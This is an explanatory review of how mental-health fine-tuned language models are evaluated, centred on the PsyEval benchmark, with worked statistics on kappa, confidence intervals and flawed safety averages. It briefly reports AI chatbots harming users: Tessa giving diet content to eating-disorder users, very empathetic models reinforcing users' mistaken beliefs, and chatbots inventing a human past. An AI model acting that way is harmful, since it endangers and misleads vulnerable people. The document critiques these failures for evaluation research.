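# Evaluating language models fine-tuned for mental health: PsyEval, other benchmarks and the measurement of clinical quality

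## What is being tested and what counts as clinical quality

Evaluating a language model fine-tuned for mental health means measuring how well it meets the standards of good mental-health care. These models are usually chatbots or text classifiers, and most evaluation work dates from 2023 or later. Researchers give the models exam questions, ask them to label social-media posts, have clinicians rate their replies, and have them talk to simulated clients (other language models playing a person who seeks help). Much more rarely, they give a model to people with a diagnosis and see whether their symptoms change. A model can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another, so it helps to know first what each kind of model is for and what "good" could mean.

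A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection that the developer has chosen, such as counselling dialogues. The model that goes in is the base model, and the one that comes out is the fine-tuned model. GPT, Claude and Gemini, which nobody trained specially for mental health, are general-purpose models. In the notation of Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *MentaLLaMA*, fine-tuning looks for the parameters φ, the model's internal numbers, that maximise

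$$\sum_{(q,r)}\ \sum_{j} \log P_{\phi}(r_j \mid q,\, r_{<j})$$

Here q is the input (for example, a post and a question about it), r is the answer in the training collection, and r_j is the j-th token of that answer. The sum rises as the model gives the collected answers a higher probability, so it measures imitation. The formula does not account for whether an answer ever helped anybody.

Developers can fine-tune a model by adjusting all its parameters, or by freezing most of them and training a small added module, which takes far less computing. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe both methods in *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, a survey of the field. They write that fine-tuning fits the model to the task but can also amplify biases in the training data and make the model worse on cases unlike those it trained on. Some developers add a stage in which the model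 learns from preferences between replies. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PsyLite Technical Report*, did this with a small counselling model built on InternLM2.5-7B-chat.

### The kinds of fine-tuned model

The simplest models label text. MentaLLaMA is Meta's LLaMA2 fine-tuned on 105,000 samples from ten existing collections of social-media posts and text messages. It answers questions such as whether a writer shows signs of depression or what is causing their stress, and adds a short explanation. Experts wrote 350 explanations as examples, and ChatGPT wrote those for the whole collection from prompts that included the correct label. *Mental-LLM* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents Mental-Alpaca, which also predicts conditions such as stress, depression and suicide risk from online posts. Its developers warned that their technical results "do not imply deployability". Neither model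 was trained to conduct a counselling session, and a high score for labelling posts is no evidence that it could.

A counselling model replies to the person, so its developers need conversations to train it on. Real ones are confidential, and several of the openly available models were instead trained on dialogues written by another language model. *SMILE* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to turn single questions and answers from a Chinese support forum into 55,165 multi-turn conversations for training MeChat. *CPsyCoun* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) started from 3,134 written case reports on two Chinese counselling platforms. It prompted the model GLM-4 to act as a supervisor and turn each report into a counselling note, then to act as the counsellor and write out the session. CPsyCounX was trained on these sessions. Chen, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *SoulChat*, thought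 that language models rush to give advice when people want to feel heard, so they trained a model of the same name on over two million samples of replies that question, comfort and listen.

EmoLLM is a family of models. Its developers list fine-tuning recipes for InternLM2, Qwen, Baichuan2, Mixtral and other base models, with sizes from half a billion to more than 20 billion parameters. A score for "EmoLLM" therefore means little unless we know which model was tested.

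These counselling models are now old. The earlier specialised models scored very low in the tests of *PsychēChat* (2026), a newer counselling system. Its developers suspect that this is because the earlier models had short training dialogues and weak base models.

Commercial and trial systems have been developed with more data or clinical input. Slingshot AI trained Ash on over 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts and then on clinicians' annotations, according to *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors from the company. Dartmouth College began work on Therabot in 2019. Its training dialogues simulate sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour), and Psychiatric News (2025) reported that a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist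 were on the team that developed them. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot as the first generative AI mental-health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial.

Anyone testing a product also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the model with its safeguards. Ash, for example, has a filter that checks messages before they reach the user, and a second language model confirms or overrules each alarm. In 2025, Hull and colleagues ran ten difficult prompts a hundred times each. The model alone passed 87.7% of the time, and the filter caught every failure.

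Ten prompts is very few, but no number of prompts could cover everything a language model might say. Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues point out in *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks* that a tester can check every path through an older chatbot that follows a fixed script, whereas a language model produces new sentences in response to new input. They cite Tessa, a scripted eating-disorder chatbot that gave users diet content after it was upgraded to generative AI, allegedly without its researchers' knowledge. Every test in this field is a sample, and its results depend heavily on what the testers thought to include.

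### The parts of clinical quality

"Clinical quality" here means how far a reply or conversation meets the standards of good mental-health care, and it has parts that researchers can test separately:

- Knowledge: whether the model has the facts, for example that a patient on lithium needs monitoring. Exam questions test this cheaply.
- Assessment and diagnosis: whether it can work out from what a person writes what may be wrong, and how severe it is.
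- Counselling skill: how it conducts the conversation, which includes listening, asking useful questions, and fitting a technique to the person.
- Crisis safety: whether it notices that someone may be in danger and responds properly.
- Effect on the person: whether people who use it get better, get worse or stay the same.

*PsyEval* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark from which much of this literature starts, divides its tests into knowledge, diagnosis and emotional support. It places questions about crises under knowledge, but choosing the right crisis procedure from four options is a different task from noticing a crisis that nobody has announced. Flathers and colleagues also separate knowledge from clinical reasoning, and put a check of privacy, security and cost before both.

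An invented example shows how a model can do well on one part of clinical quality and badly on another. Someone writes: "I've hardly slept since the divorce. Yesterday I gave my dog to my sister for good. I feel calm now, for the first time in months."

One reply reads: "I'm so glad some calm has come after such a hard stretch. Giving up your dog must have hurt, and it shows how much you care about him. What has helped you find this peace?" Another reads: "Giving away a pet and suddenly feeling calm can be warning signs of suicide. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you are, call a crisis line now."

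A rater who scores empathy will probably prefer the warm reply, which reflects the feeling, picks up a detail and ends on an open question. But that reply also congratulates a person who may have decided to die. The blunt reply recognises the signs and asks directly about suicide, so it does well on knowledge, assessment and crisis safety, but it reads like a leaflet and the person may close the app. An average over all the criteria could give the two replies the same score, which would be a poor guide to which model to release. The replies also don't show what the person did next.

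Flathers and colleagues note that high exam scores do not predict how a model handles open-ended clinical scenarios. Performance can also differ between counselling skills. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions...*, reports that researchers scored a chatbot's sessions with a scale made for human therapists and found that it showed a great deal of empathy but was inconsistent in adapting cognitive behavioural techniques to the user.

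The choice of scale can reverse a ranking and change whether fine-tuning appears to help. *CARE-Bench* (2025) scored counselling models on three instruments. The fine-tuned CPsyCounX and the general-purpose LLaMA3-8B tied at 3.51 on the Working Alliance Inventory, which covers agreement on goals and tasks and the bond between client and counsellor. CPsyCounX scored slightly higher on the BLRI, a scale of the counselling relationship (1.68 against 1.63), and lower on the CCS-R, a scale of counsellor competence (3.52 against 3.72).

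### Reliability, validity and agreement beyond chance

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed method for scoring the answers. Scoring free-text answers requires a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a scale, such as "0 = does not address the stated risk, 2 = includes a direct question about it".

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scorings of the same thing agree. Validity is how far a score measures what its makers say it measures. A scoring method can be reliable without being valid. For example, Hull and colleagues asked Ash's users to fill in a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, and their answers to its twelve items were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). This consistency doesn't show whether "alliance" with a piece of software is what therapists mean by the word, or whether it contributes to recovery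 in the same way.

The test that Zhang and colleagues built for CPsyCounX raises a different worry about validity. They took its 45 conversations from the MeChat collection, which ChatGPT wrote, including the clients' lines, and had GPT-4 score the models' replies. Those scores may match what a counsellor would think, but that has to be checked.

Reliability has standard measures, the most obvious being the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. Yang and colleagues used it to compare ChatGPT's labels with the existing labels in ten collections. Agreement passed 90% on seven of them but fell below 80% on loneliness and on interpersonal risk factors, which are more subjective, even though ChatGPT was given the existing label. The percentage alone can overstate reliability because two raters will often agree by chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the other.

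Suppose two clinicians each read the same 100 replies and mark every one as safe or unsafe:

| | Clinician B: safe | Clinician B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Clinician A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 replies, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.90. Now imagine that each had handed out the same number of "safe" and "unsafe" marks at random, without reading. Both would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance alone gives an agreement p_e of 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually filled:

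$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, so 0.44 is much less impressive than 90% raw agreement. The low kappa reflects the disagreement in the table about unsafe replies. Of the 15 replies that at least one clinician called unsafe, both called only five unsafe. If both had called 45 replies safe and 45 unsafe, and disagreed on the other 10, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Dangerous replies are usually rare, so raw agreement overstates the raters' reliability most where mistakes do the most harm.

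This form of kappa suits two raters who sort items into categories. For scores on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, can handle more raters and missing ratings. None of these statistics shows which rater is right, and agreement can be high when two clinicians make the same mistakes.

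### Why mental health is hard to score

Researchers can check a model that reads X-rays for fractures against a later scan or operation, but depression has no comparable laboratory test. Clinicians rely mostly on what the person tells them, sometimes through a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. People rate nine symptoms of depression on it for a total between 0 and 27, and a score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. Jin and colleagues note that people often misjudge their own condition, and may describe symptoms vaguely, arrive with a fixed idea of what they have, or hold things back out of shame. They add that many people have several disorders at once.

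Labels on social-media posts are even weaker. Just over half of the samples in MentaLLaMA's data come from a single Reddit collection labelled by "weak supervision", meaning that an automatic rule assigned the labels without a person judging each post. A classifier that matches those labels has learned the rule, but may not have learned anything about illness.

Counselling is also hard to evaluate because competent professionals work in different ways. The case reports behind CPsyCounX name more than 250 methods, which Zhang and colleagues sorted into seven schools of therapy. If a client says "I ruin everything", a cognitive behavioural therapist might ask for the evidence, a humanistic one might reflect the despair back, and a psychoanalytic one might wonder whose voice that is. A rubric based on one school will give lower scores to good work from another, which is one possible reason experts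 disagree in rating studies. The same problem affects automatic scoring. *PsychēChat* criticises ESC-Eval, a benchmark used to test the system, for favouring explicit advice or information in every turn, which is out of step with professional counselling. A model designed to hold back advice, such as SoulChat, would lose marks on such a test for doing so.

There is no agreed set of criteria for clinical quality. SoulChat's developers scored content, empathy, helpfulness and safety, while Zhang and colleagues chose comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. Only safety appears on both lists, and the two groups may define it differently.

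A rater can score a reply within a minute of reading it, but the benefit or harm of counselling may take months to appear, and by then much else has happened in the person's life. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes measurements of Therabot's users after four and eight weeks, and Hull and colleagues followed Ash's users for ten. Neither trial would have detected a relapse months later. Longer studies face a problem that drug trials do not, because a drug stays the same throughout its trial while developers update language models frequently. Flathers and colleagues warn that a new version can partly or wholly invalidate an evaluation of the old one, so by the end of a two-year follow-up, the model studied might well be unavailable.

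## PsyEval: how it was built and what it found

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published PsyEval in November 2023 with six sub-tasks. Their June 2024 revision, the source of the PsyEval numbers below, has five. Four of these reuse existing collections, and only the crisis questions are new. The similarly named *PsychEval* (Pan, 2026) is a different benchmark, for counselling over several sessions and in several schools of therapy.

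| Task | Source | Items | Language | What the model has to produce | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE-mental | US medical licensing exam questions | 727 | English | One of five options | 20% |
| Crisis Response QA | Two crisis manuals | 153 | English | One of four options | 25% |
| Diagnosis from online text | SMHD, a collection of social-media posts | 500 | English | One or more of nine conditions | – |
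| Diagnosis from dialogue | D4, a collection of simulated consultations | 130 | Chinese | Two ratings, each from 0 to 3 | 25% on each |
| Counselling | PsyQA, questions and answers from a support platform | 100 | Chinese | A written reply | – |

Jin and colleagues tested twelve models. Three came from OpenAI: GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one of which accepted longer texts. Six were small general-purpose models with six or seven billion parameters, such as LLaMA2. The other three were fine-tuned: MentaLLaMA, Mental-Alpaca and MedAlpaca, which its developers trained on medical flashcards, wikis and dialogues.

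Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose models that PsyEval tested, so those scores are now only of historical interest. PsyEval still matters because later benchmarks reuse parts of it and because it tested fine-tuned and general-purpose models on the same items. How it was built also explains several results that look like findings about the models.

### The exam and crisis questions

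The exam questions come from MedQA, a public collection of questions from medical board exams. Jin and colleagues used only those from the first two steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), because the third is less of a question-and-answer test. Step 1 covers basic science and Step 2 clinical knowledge. The researchers searched these for mental-health keywords, then read the results to remove irrelevant questions, since words such as "anxiety" and "sleepless" are also common in general medicine. This method would miss any relevant question that contained none of the keywords.

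GPT-4 answered 67.68% of the 727 questions correctly, and the two GPT-3.5 models about 45%. All nine smaller models, including the fine-tuned ones, scored between 20% and 28.4%, and guessing would give 20%. Jin and colleagues list a passing score of 67.17% and an average of 79.5% among people who pass, but these figures are for the whole licensing exam, so they are only a rough guide to how a doctor would score on the mental-health questions.

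No other model reached 60% at the time, but that result is now badly out of date. In March 2026, Xiong, Wang and colleagues reported in *TrustMH-Bench* that GPT-5.1 scored 87.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 81.7% on a test also called USMLE-Mental. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, scored 61.7%. MentaLLaMA scored 24.7%, close to its PsyEval score of 25.58%.

Jin and colleagues also concluded that mental health is harder for language models than medicine in general. They based this on GPT-3.5-turbo's scores of 49.68% on their Step 1 questions and 41.77% on their Step 2 questions, compared with 55.8% and 59.1% for ChatGPT on the full exam in an earlier study. The two studies used different questions and ran the models separately, so the gap could come from the questions or the set-up as easily as from the subject. Testing the same model with the same prompt on a matching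 set of non-psychiatric MedQA questions would have been a much better comparison.

For Crisis Response QA, the team turned key passages from two manuals into pairs of questions and answers. One manual comes from the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the other from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy organisation. GPT-4 then wrote three wrong answers to each question, and medical students reviewed the results. Some of this material is therefore guidance for police officers who are physically present. A chatbot can't do most of what an officer can. It does need to find words that keep a person talking, but that skill is hard to test with four options.

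The scores are much higher here. GPT-4 answered 142 of the 153 questions correctly (92.81%), and LLaMA2, which scored barely above guessing on the exam, answered 119 correctly (77.78%). Crisis advice may be closer to common sense than pharmacology is. The wrong answers may also be easy to spot. A language model prompted to write three false answers to "What should you do first?" may well produce ones that sound harsh or careless, which a test-taker could reject without knowing crisis procedure. Showing the models the four options without the question would test how often they can pick the right answer from the wording alone.

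GPT-4 also wrote the wrong options for the test it took. It will probably recognise them as wrong, which could inflate its score. The effect on the ranking looks limited, since GPT-3.5-turbo got 135 questions right without that advantage. But if the wrong options are too easy for all the models, every model's score on this test is inflated, and GPT-4's 92.81% is a poor guide to how it would have done with wrong options written by experienced crisis workers.

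### Diagnosis from posts and from dialogues

SMHD (Self-reported Mental Health Diagnoses) contains posts by social-media users with one or more conditions and by matched users without any. Jin and colleagues used a classifier to pick the sixteen posts by each user that were most relevant to mental illness. They then drew 50 users at random for each of nine conditions and another 50 who had several conditions. The model reads a user's sixteen posts, which average 6,421 characters in total, and names the disorder or disorders the user may have.

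GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, which accepts longer texts, did best. It scored 86% on anxiety and 74% on depression, but only 50% on post-traumatic stress disorder and 28% on users with several disorders. GPT-4 did worse than both GPT-3.5 models in every category, scoring 42% on depression. Across all 500 users, the category scores average 62.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo-16k and 40.6% for GPT-4.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 listing symptoms from the text and then inferring an illness, which meant it recognised depression only where a user had explicitly described depressive symptoms. They consider this method mechanical and say it misses the state the writer was in.

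The test's design suggests another reading. The nine groups of 50 and the 50 users with several conditions make up all 500 users, so everyone in the test has a diagnosis, and the prompt lists the possible ones. A model can only gain by naming a disorder on thin evidence, because there are no healthy users to mislabel. If it holds back until it sees symptoms, it loses marks for what a psychiatrist might call good practice. SMHD includes matched users without a condition, and adding them would have made the test fairer.

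Jin and colleagues also don't say how they score a reply that names several disorders; they give the metric only as accuracy. If "depression, anxiety or PTSD" counts as correct for a user with PTSD, models that list many disorders will score well even if they diagnose poorly.

The dialogue task uses D4, a set of 1,339 simulated conversations in Chinese between a doctor and a patient. Clinicians scored each one for depression risk and for suicide risk. Because running the models cost money, Jin and colleagues tested them on a random tenth of the set (130 dialogues). The model had to rate both risks as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (severe) and return the ratings in a fixed format along with its reasoning.

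GPT-4 matched the clinicians' depression rating for 48 of the 130 dialogues (36.92%), and GPT-3.5-turbo did so for 67 (51.54%). GPT-4 rated suicide risk correctly for 90 dialogues (69.23%), and GPT-3.5-turbo for 84 (64.62%).

All nine smaller models scored below 25% on both ratings. Guessing at random among the four levels would average 25%, whatever the correct answers were. On suicide risk, Alpaca and MedAlpaca each matched the clinicians for 12 dialogues, while random guessing would have matched about 32. Chance can't explain a shortfall that large. Either the models kept choosing the same wrong level, or many of their replies contained no usable rating and counted as wrong.

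The second explanation seems likely for several of them. Jin and colleagues list six of the nine as English-only models, and the dialogues are in Chinese and average 3,641 characters. The small models that can handle Chinese did better but still scored below 25%. A model that scored 9% could not do the task as set, but it might still be able to recognise suicide risk in an English conversation.

More recent models do well on D4, although the newer numbers are on a different scale. Xiong and colleagues asked models for a depression level from 0 to 5 and calculated the correlation between their answers and the human ratings. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.824, GPT-5.1 0.820 and MentaLLaMA 0.591. These figures don't measure accuracy. A model that always answered one level too high would have a perfect correlation but zero accuracy, a serious fault in a tool that decides who needs urgent help.

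Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2026) write in *PsychiatryBench* that relying on small collections of clinical interviews, social-media posts and synthetic dialogues limits the clinical validity of benchmarks in this field. They took their own 5,188 items from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks instead. Their criticism applies to both of PsyEval's diagnostic tasks, which use posts and simulated consultations.

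### How much 130 dialogues can show

The 130 dialogues are a sample, and another random tenth of D4 would have given GPT-4 a somewhat different score. We can estimate how different. If a model is right on a share p of n items, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.369 \times 0.631}{130}} \approx 0.042$$

for GPT-4's 48 correct answers. A 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors to either side:

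$$0.369 \pm 1.96 \times 0.042 \approx 0.286 \text{ to } 0.452$$

So the test is compatible with a true accuracy from about 29% to 45%. The Wilson interval, a formula that works better for small samples, gives 29.1% to 45.5%. If we drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. The calculation covers only random sampling error. It assumes the clinicians' labels are correct and does not test whether simulated patients talk like real ones.

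GPT-3.5-turbo scored 14.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on depression. If the two scores are treated as independent, the interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 27 points, so GPT-3.5-turbo was probably better at this task, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. On suicide risk, GPT-4 led by 4.6 points, with a margin of about 11 points either way, so the true order could easily be the reverse. That lead amounts to six dialogues, which is little basis for choosing GPT-4 over GPT-3.5-turbo for suicide screening.

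Because the two models rated the same dialogues, an analyst can compare them with a more sensitive test. Dialogues that both got right or both got wrong don't show which model is better, so the analyst would look only at those that one model got right and the other got wrong, and test whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. This requires each model's answer to each item, not just total scores, which is a good reason for benchmark developers to publish individual answers.

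The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. For a model that is right half the time, the margin is about 14 points with 50 items, 8 with 153 and 4 with 727. Most individual conditions in the posts task therefore have too few items to distinguish two models that are ten points apart. Running GPT-4 on all 1,339 dialogues would have reduced its margin on depression from about 8 points to under 3.

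Larger tests can also fail to separate models that perform similarly. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations and found that the leading ones were statistically tied. The order of those models in a ranking may therefore not reflect real differences in performance.

### The counselling task

PsyQA holds about 22,000 questions that people posted on a Chinese mental-health platform and 56,000 long answers to them. Jin and colleagues drew 100 of the questions at random for a task they call psychological counselling. The model sees one message and writes one reply. It is also given a sequence of strategies to follow in that reply, so it doesn't have to decide whether to comfort the person, ask for more detail or suggest something, though such decisions are a large part of counselling.

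The automatic scores were BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, and distinct-1 and distinct-2, which measure variety of wording. Jin and colleagues also used seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 3. Fluency, coherence, relevance and helpfulness came from PsyQA. The other three came from EPITOME, a scheme for rating empathy in text: emotional reactions, interpretations of what the person feels, and explorations of what they have left unsaid.

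GPT-4 scored the replies of every model except itself. To check these scores, eight human evaluators rated replies to 60 of the questions from the six strongest models, with four people on each. Jin and colleagues don't describe the evaluators as clinicians, so these may not be clinician ratings. They measured consistency between GPT-4 and the evaluators with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters:

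| Criterion | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.84 |
| Coherence | 0.80 |
| Explorations | 0.77 |
| Emotional reactions | 0.75 |
| Interpretations | 0.74 |
| Helpfulness | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.71 |

These values are high for ratings of this kind, but Jin and colleagues note that medical researchers prefer a kappa above 0.8. Only fluency is clearly above that threshold, and the criteria closest to clinical quality all fall below it.

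It is also unclear whether the kappa pools GPT-4 with the four people who rated each reply. If it does, six of the ten pairs of raters contain only humans, and strong agreement among the people could hide frequent disagreement between them and GPT-4.

The average ratings suggest that something like this may have happened. GPT-4 rated the human counsellors' answers as more helpful than GPT-3.5-turbo's (2.47 against 2.28), while the human evaluators rated them as less helpful (2.63 against 2.84). The same reversal occurs for relevance. Part of it could be because the human evaluators saw only 60 of the questions. Still, a reader who saw only the kappa of 0.72 would reasonably assume that GPT-4 and the evaluators agreed on who was more helpful.

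Jin and colleagues suspect that the models received high relevance ratings partly because they often repeat the question. The rating scale supports this suspicion, because restating details of the problem is one of its criteria for relevance.

Both kinds of rater scored the counsellors higher than the models on empathy. The evaluators gave the counsellors 2.12 for emotional reactions, compared with 1.70 for GPT-4 and 1.83 for GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, even though the prompt had asked the models to be empathetic. Scores for explorations were low for both counsellors and models (1.53 for the counsellors and 1.29 for GPT-4), perhaps because people who answer forum posts don't expect a reply and so have little reason to ask questions.

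The empathy gap may well have closed since. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and it gave GPT-5.1 an average of 4.93 out of 5 for empathy in English support conversations. But they did not score human counsellors for comparison, and scores so close to the maximum can't distinguish good replies from very good ones.

### The safety score

For safety, Jin and colleagues used a classifier that Qiu, Zhao and colleagues had built in 2023 for a project called DialogueSafety. It is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model that researchers often use for sorting text. The classifier puts each reply into one of eight categories, and PsyEval turns the category into a number:

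| Score | Category | What falls into it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safe response | Correct, helpful and harmless |
| 6 | Nonfactual statement | Unsupported claims, opinions on sensitive topics |
| 5 | Unauthorised preachment | Inappropriate advice, at the extreme instructions for suicide or murder |
| 4 | Toxic language | Hate speech, abuse, social bias |
| 3 | Unamiable judgment | Negative evaluation, implicit verbal abuse |
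| 2 | Linguistic neglect | Evading the problem or changing the subject |
| 1 | Humanoid mimicry | Pretending to be a human |
| 0 | Nonsense | Contradictions, repeated phrases, confused pronouns |

This is a useful list of what can go wrong in a reply, but it doesn't work as a scale of harm. A reply that tells somebody how to kill themselves belongs in the category worth 5 points, while a reply that repeats the same phrase four times gets 0.

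Averaging makes this worse. Imagine two models that each give 80 safe replies out of 100. The first model's other 20 replies are dangerous advice, so it averages (80 × 7 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 6.60. The second model's other 20 are garbled, so it averages 5.60. The model that gives dangerous advice in a fifth of its replies therefore gets the higher safety score. GPT-3.5-turbo-16k also scored 6.60 in PsyEval. This doesn't mean that a fifth of its replies were dangerous, but the average can't rule that out.

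Human counsellors scored 6.84, GPT-4 6.62 and LLaMA2 5.32. The three fine-tuned models scored far below all the others, with MentaLLaMA at 2.88, Mental-Alpaca at 2.84 and MedAlpaca at 2.60. Jin and colleagues report that these three models often produced empty replies or repeated phrases on this task. A model with 41 safe replies and 59 nonsensical ones would average 2.87, close to MentaLLaMA's score, without giving any harmful replies. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the models were broken for this purpose, but the number of replies in each category would be needed to tell whether they were dangerous.

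The safety scale also conflicts with the empathy scale. A reply can earn EPITOME's highest mark for interpretations by describing a similar experience, and the example in PsyEval's rubric is a counsellor who mentions having anxiety attacks too. A chatbot that wrote this would be inventing a human past, for which the safety scale gives a score of only 1.

Mengyue Wu, who co-wrote PsyEval, said at a conference in Shanghai in September 2026 that some extremely warm and empathetic models are the most fragile in safety tests, and that unlimited empathy can reinforce a user's mistaken beliefs, as 季 (2026) reports in *AI对心理健康意味着什么*. PsyEval could hardly have detected this tension between warmth and safety, because broken text lowers its empathy and safety scores together, which makes the two appear linked, and because none of its eight safety categories is specifically about agreeing with a user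 who is wrong.

### What happened to the fine-tuned models

PsyEval includes the likely base models for all three fine-tuned models. MentaLLaMA is based on LLaMA2, and Mental-Alpaca and MedAlpaca are based on Alpaca, a general-purpose version of the original LLaMA. Below, the figures for posts are averages over the ten groups of users.

| Test | LLaMA2 | MentaLLaMA | Alpaca | Mental-Alpaca | MedAlpaca |
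|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE-mental (%) | 25.44 | 25.58 | 24.76 | 25.17 | 28.34 |
| Crisis Response QA (%) | 77.78 | 53.59 | 56.21 | 55.56 | 53.59 |
| Diagnosis from posts (%) | 47.0 | 26.8 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 16.0 |
| Depression risk, dialogues (%) | 16.15 | 19.23 | 12.31 | 19.23 | 11.54 |
| Suicide risk, dialogues (%) | 10.77 | 17.69 | 9.23 | 12.31 | 9.23 |
| Fluency, scored by GPT-4 (1–3) | 2.65 | 1.55 | 2.31 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
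| Safety score (0–7) | 5.32 | 2.88 | 5.16 | 2.84 | 2.60 |

Jin and colleagues conclude from the exam questions that fine-tuning on medical text improves mental-health knowledge, and that MentaLLaMA and Mental-Alpaca show a moderate if limited improvement. The differences are too small to support this. MentaLLaMA answered one more of the 727 questions correctly than LLaMA2, a lead of 0.14 percentage points. Mental-Alpaca answered three more correctly than Alpaca. MedAlpaca answered 26 more, a gain of 3.6 points, but the margin of error for that difference is about 4.5 points if we treat the two scores as independent.

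Even MentaLLaMA's one-question improvement over LLaMA2 is doubtful, because LLaMA2's row probably contains a small error that is still larger than the improvement. For the other eleven models, the published Step 1 and Step 2 percentages fit a split into 308 and 419 questions and combine to the overall scores. LLaMA2's two percentages combine to about 25.1%, but the paper gives 25.44%.

On the crisis questions, MentaLLaMA got 82 right and LLaMA2 got 119. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Jin and colleagues correctly say that all three fine-tuned models did worse than the models they came from, but only MentaLLaMA's decline is clear. Mental-Alpaca got one fewer question right than its base model, and MedAlpaca got four fewer.

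Training on posts may have weakened something that LLaMA2 had used to answer the crisis questions. This seems more likely than the other possible cause, that fine-tuning changed the form of the answers. MentaLLaMA learned to label posts and explain the labels, whereas the exam prompt required a single letter and no explanation. But if it had often failed to give a letter, its score on the five-option exam should have dropped below the 20% expected from guessing, and it didn't. The comparison itself is also somewhat uncertain. MentaLLaMA's developers started from the chat version of LLaMA2, while Jin and colleagues say only that they tested the 7B version, which may not have been the chat version.

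The result for posts is the most surprising, since MentaLLaMA was made to read posts. It averaged 26.8%, while LLaMA2 averaged 47.0%. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which they list as about 2,000 tokens for MentaLLaMA and 4,000 for LLaMA2. At roughly four characters per token, sixteen posts of average length take up about 1,600 tokens. That leaves little space in MentaLLaMA's window for the instructions and the answer, and the longest sets of posts would not fit at all.

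Alpaca and Mental-Alpaca make a fairer comparison because both have the shorter context window. Mental-Alpaca did better than Alpaca in all ten groups of users, averaging 27.4% against 20.8%, so fine-tuning on posts probably helped with reading posts when the window stayed the same. MedAlpaca, fine-tuned on medical material instead, did worse than Alpaca in every group.

The collapse on the counselling task is also confounded by language, because PsyQA is in Chinese and Jin and colleagues list all three fine-tuned models as English-only. Language alone can't explain the collapse, though, since LLaMA2 and Alpaca are also listed as English-only and scored above 5 for safety and above 2.3 for fluency. A fair summary is that fine-tuning on narrow English material severely damaged these models' ability to write a supportive reply in Chinese, a task nobody would have deployed them for. PsyEval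 has no English counselling task, so it can't show whether the damage extended to the language their users write in.

None of the three is a counselling model, so the empty replies reveal very little about models such as SoulChat or MeChat. Xiong and colleagues tested SoulChat2, a successor to SoulChat, and it answered 54.3% of their exam questions correctly, more than twice MentaLLaMA's score. SoulChat2's base model was not among the twelve models they tested, so the gap could be due entirely to a stronger base model rather than to training on counselling dialogues.

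## Testing clinical knowledge and diagnosis

Exam questions are the easiest way to compare a counselling model such as SoulChat2 with other models. Each question has one correct answer, so a program can mark thousands of replies and nobody has to settle disagreements between raters. Good questions are hard to get, however, and some of the best-known exam results for language models depend heavily on where the questions came from or on a fault in how the test was run.

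### Building the questions

The National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC) runs the exams that American states use to license counsellors. To build the exam described in its *Examination Specifications* (2026), NBCC surveyed over 14,000 counsellors about their work, identified 101 key tasks, and gave each of six domains a fixed share of the exam. New questions first appear unscored in live exams so that NBCC can see how candidates answer them.

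Experts then set the pass mark with the Angoff method. For each question i, they estimate the probability p_i that a barely qualified candidate would answer it correctly. With n scored questions, the pass mark is

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

averaged over the experts. Replacing an easy question (p = 0.9) with a hard one (p = 0.4) lowers the pass mark by half a point, so a pass mark is only valid for a particular set of questions. NBCC's *Candidate Handbook for National Certified Counselor Certification* (2024) confirms that it varies slightly between versions of the National Counselor Examination (NCE).

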